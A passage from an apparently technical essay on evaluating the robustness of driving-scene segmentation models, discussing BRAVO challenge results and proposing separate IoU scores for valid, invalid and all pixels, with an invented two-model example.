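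Across the submissions, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). In one team's experiments, the largest DINOv2 network with a Mask2Former decoder was the best of the seven configurations at detecting unfamiliar objects. At the threshold that caught 95 percent of those objects' pixels, it wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the valid pixels, compared with 15.3 percent with a linear decoder. But its semantic score was only 49.7, compared with 70.0 for the linear version, and its index was 64.5, compared with 76.1. Someone who mainly needs to detect unfamiliar objects would choose the Mask2Former version, but could not tell this from the index.

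A second track allowed training on several datasets instead of Cityscapes alone. Its best entry had an index of 62.6, well below that of the first track's winner, though the teams also used different networks. UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025), the workshop's page for the following edition, lists the same six test sets and a new track for models trained only on synthetic data.

Scores on the masked synthetic images can agree well with scores on real ones. Overall results on the flare images correlated at 0.92 with results on ACDC's foggy images and at 0.75 with results on its night images. The published comparison doesn't include scores for the same flare images without the masks, so it is unclear whether the masks contributed to this agreement.

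### Separate scores for valid, invalid and all pixels

Splitting a robustness score is not a new idea. *WildDash*, the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, calculates robustness separately for each visual hazard and argues that this describes an algorithm better. Benchmarks could split their scores by region as well, using the invalid mask to report three values for each condition:

- IoU on valid pixels measures how well a model labels what a person can recognize in the image. A low value points to a weakness of the model.
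- IoU on labeled invalid pixels measures how much a model gets right from faint evidence, context or habit. It doesn't show which of these the model used.
- IoU on all labeled pixels measures how much of the labeled scene the model gets right, whatever the reason for its errors. It is the closest of the three to what matters for the car.

The benchmark computes each of the first two scores by counting true positives, false positives and false negatives only within its own region. For each class, the IoU on all pixels lies between the other two because its counts are the sums of theirs.

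For invalid pixels, the benchmark should also report how often the model is right, abstains or is confidently wrong, using a confidence threshold chosen beforehand on other images. The next table shows why by comparing two invented models on a class with 80 valid pixels, 20 invalid pixels and no false positives.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid pixels: correct | 68 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
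| Invalid pixels: correct | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Invalid pixels: abstained | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Invalid pixels: confidently wrong | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| IoU on all pixels, with abstentions as misses | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| UIoU | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Model A leads model B by 8 points in IoU but trails it by 8 points in UIoU. The scores disagree because, according to the separate counts, the models are almost equally good at recognizing what is visible, but A guesses where B abstains. A developer whose driving software can respond to uncertainty would probably prefer B, but A may be the better choice if the software needs a class for every pixel.

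To measure robustness, the benchmark also needs a clear-weather score for the same region. In the earlier example, accuracy on people seemed to rise from 88 to 93 percent in fog because the distant people were left out of the foggy score. Applying the foggy image's mask to the clear image removes them from both scores and reveals a drop from 95 to 93 percent. Synthetic pairs allow this comparison pixel by pixel. ACDC's labeled reference images allow only a rough comparison, and only for things that don't move, such as roads and buildings.

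The labels for ACDC's test images are private, so the evaluation server would have to compute the separate scores for them. Synthetic images need masks first. Software could derive these from the transmittance of simulated fog and, for frost, mark every pixel that the frost picture has turned completely white. For noise and blur, annotators would have to judge at least a sample.

Rare classes may have too few invalid pixels for a stable IoU, so a benchmark should publish the number of pixels used to compute each value, along with the share of pixels that have no label. A pedestrian whom no annotation aid revealed is missing from all three scores.
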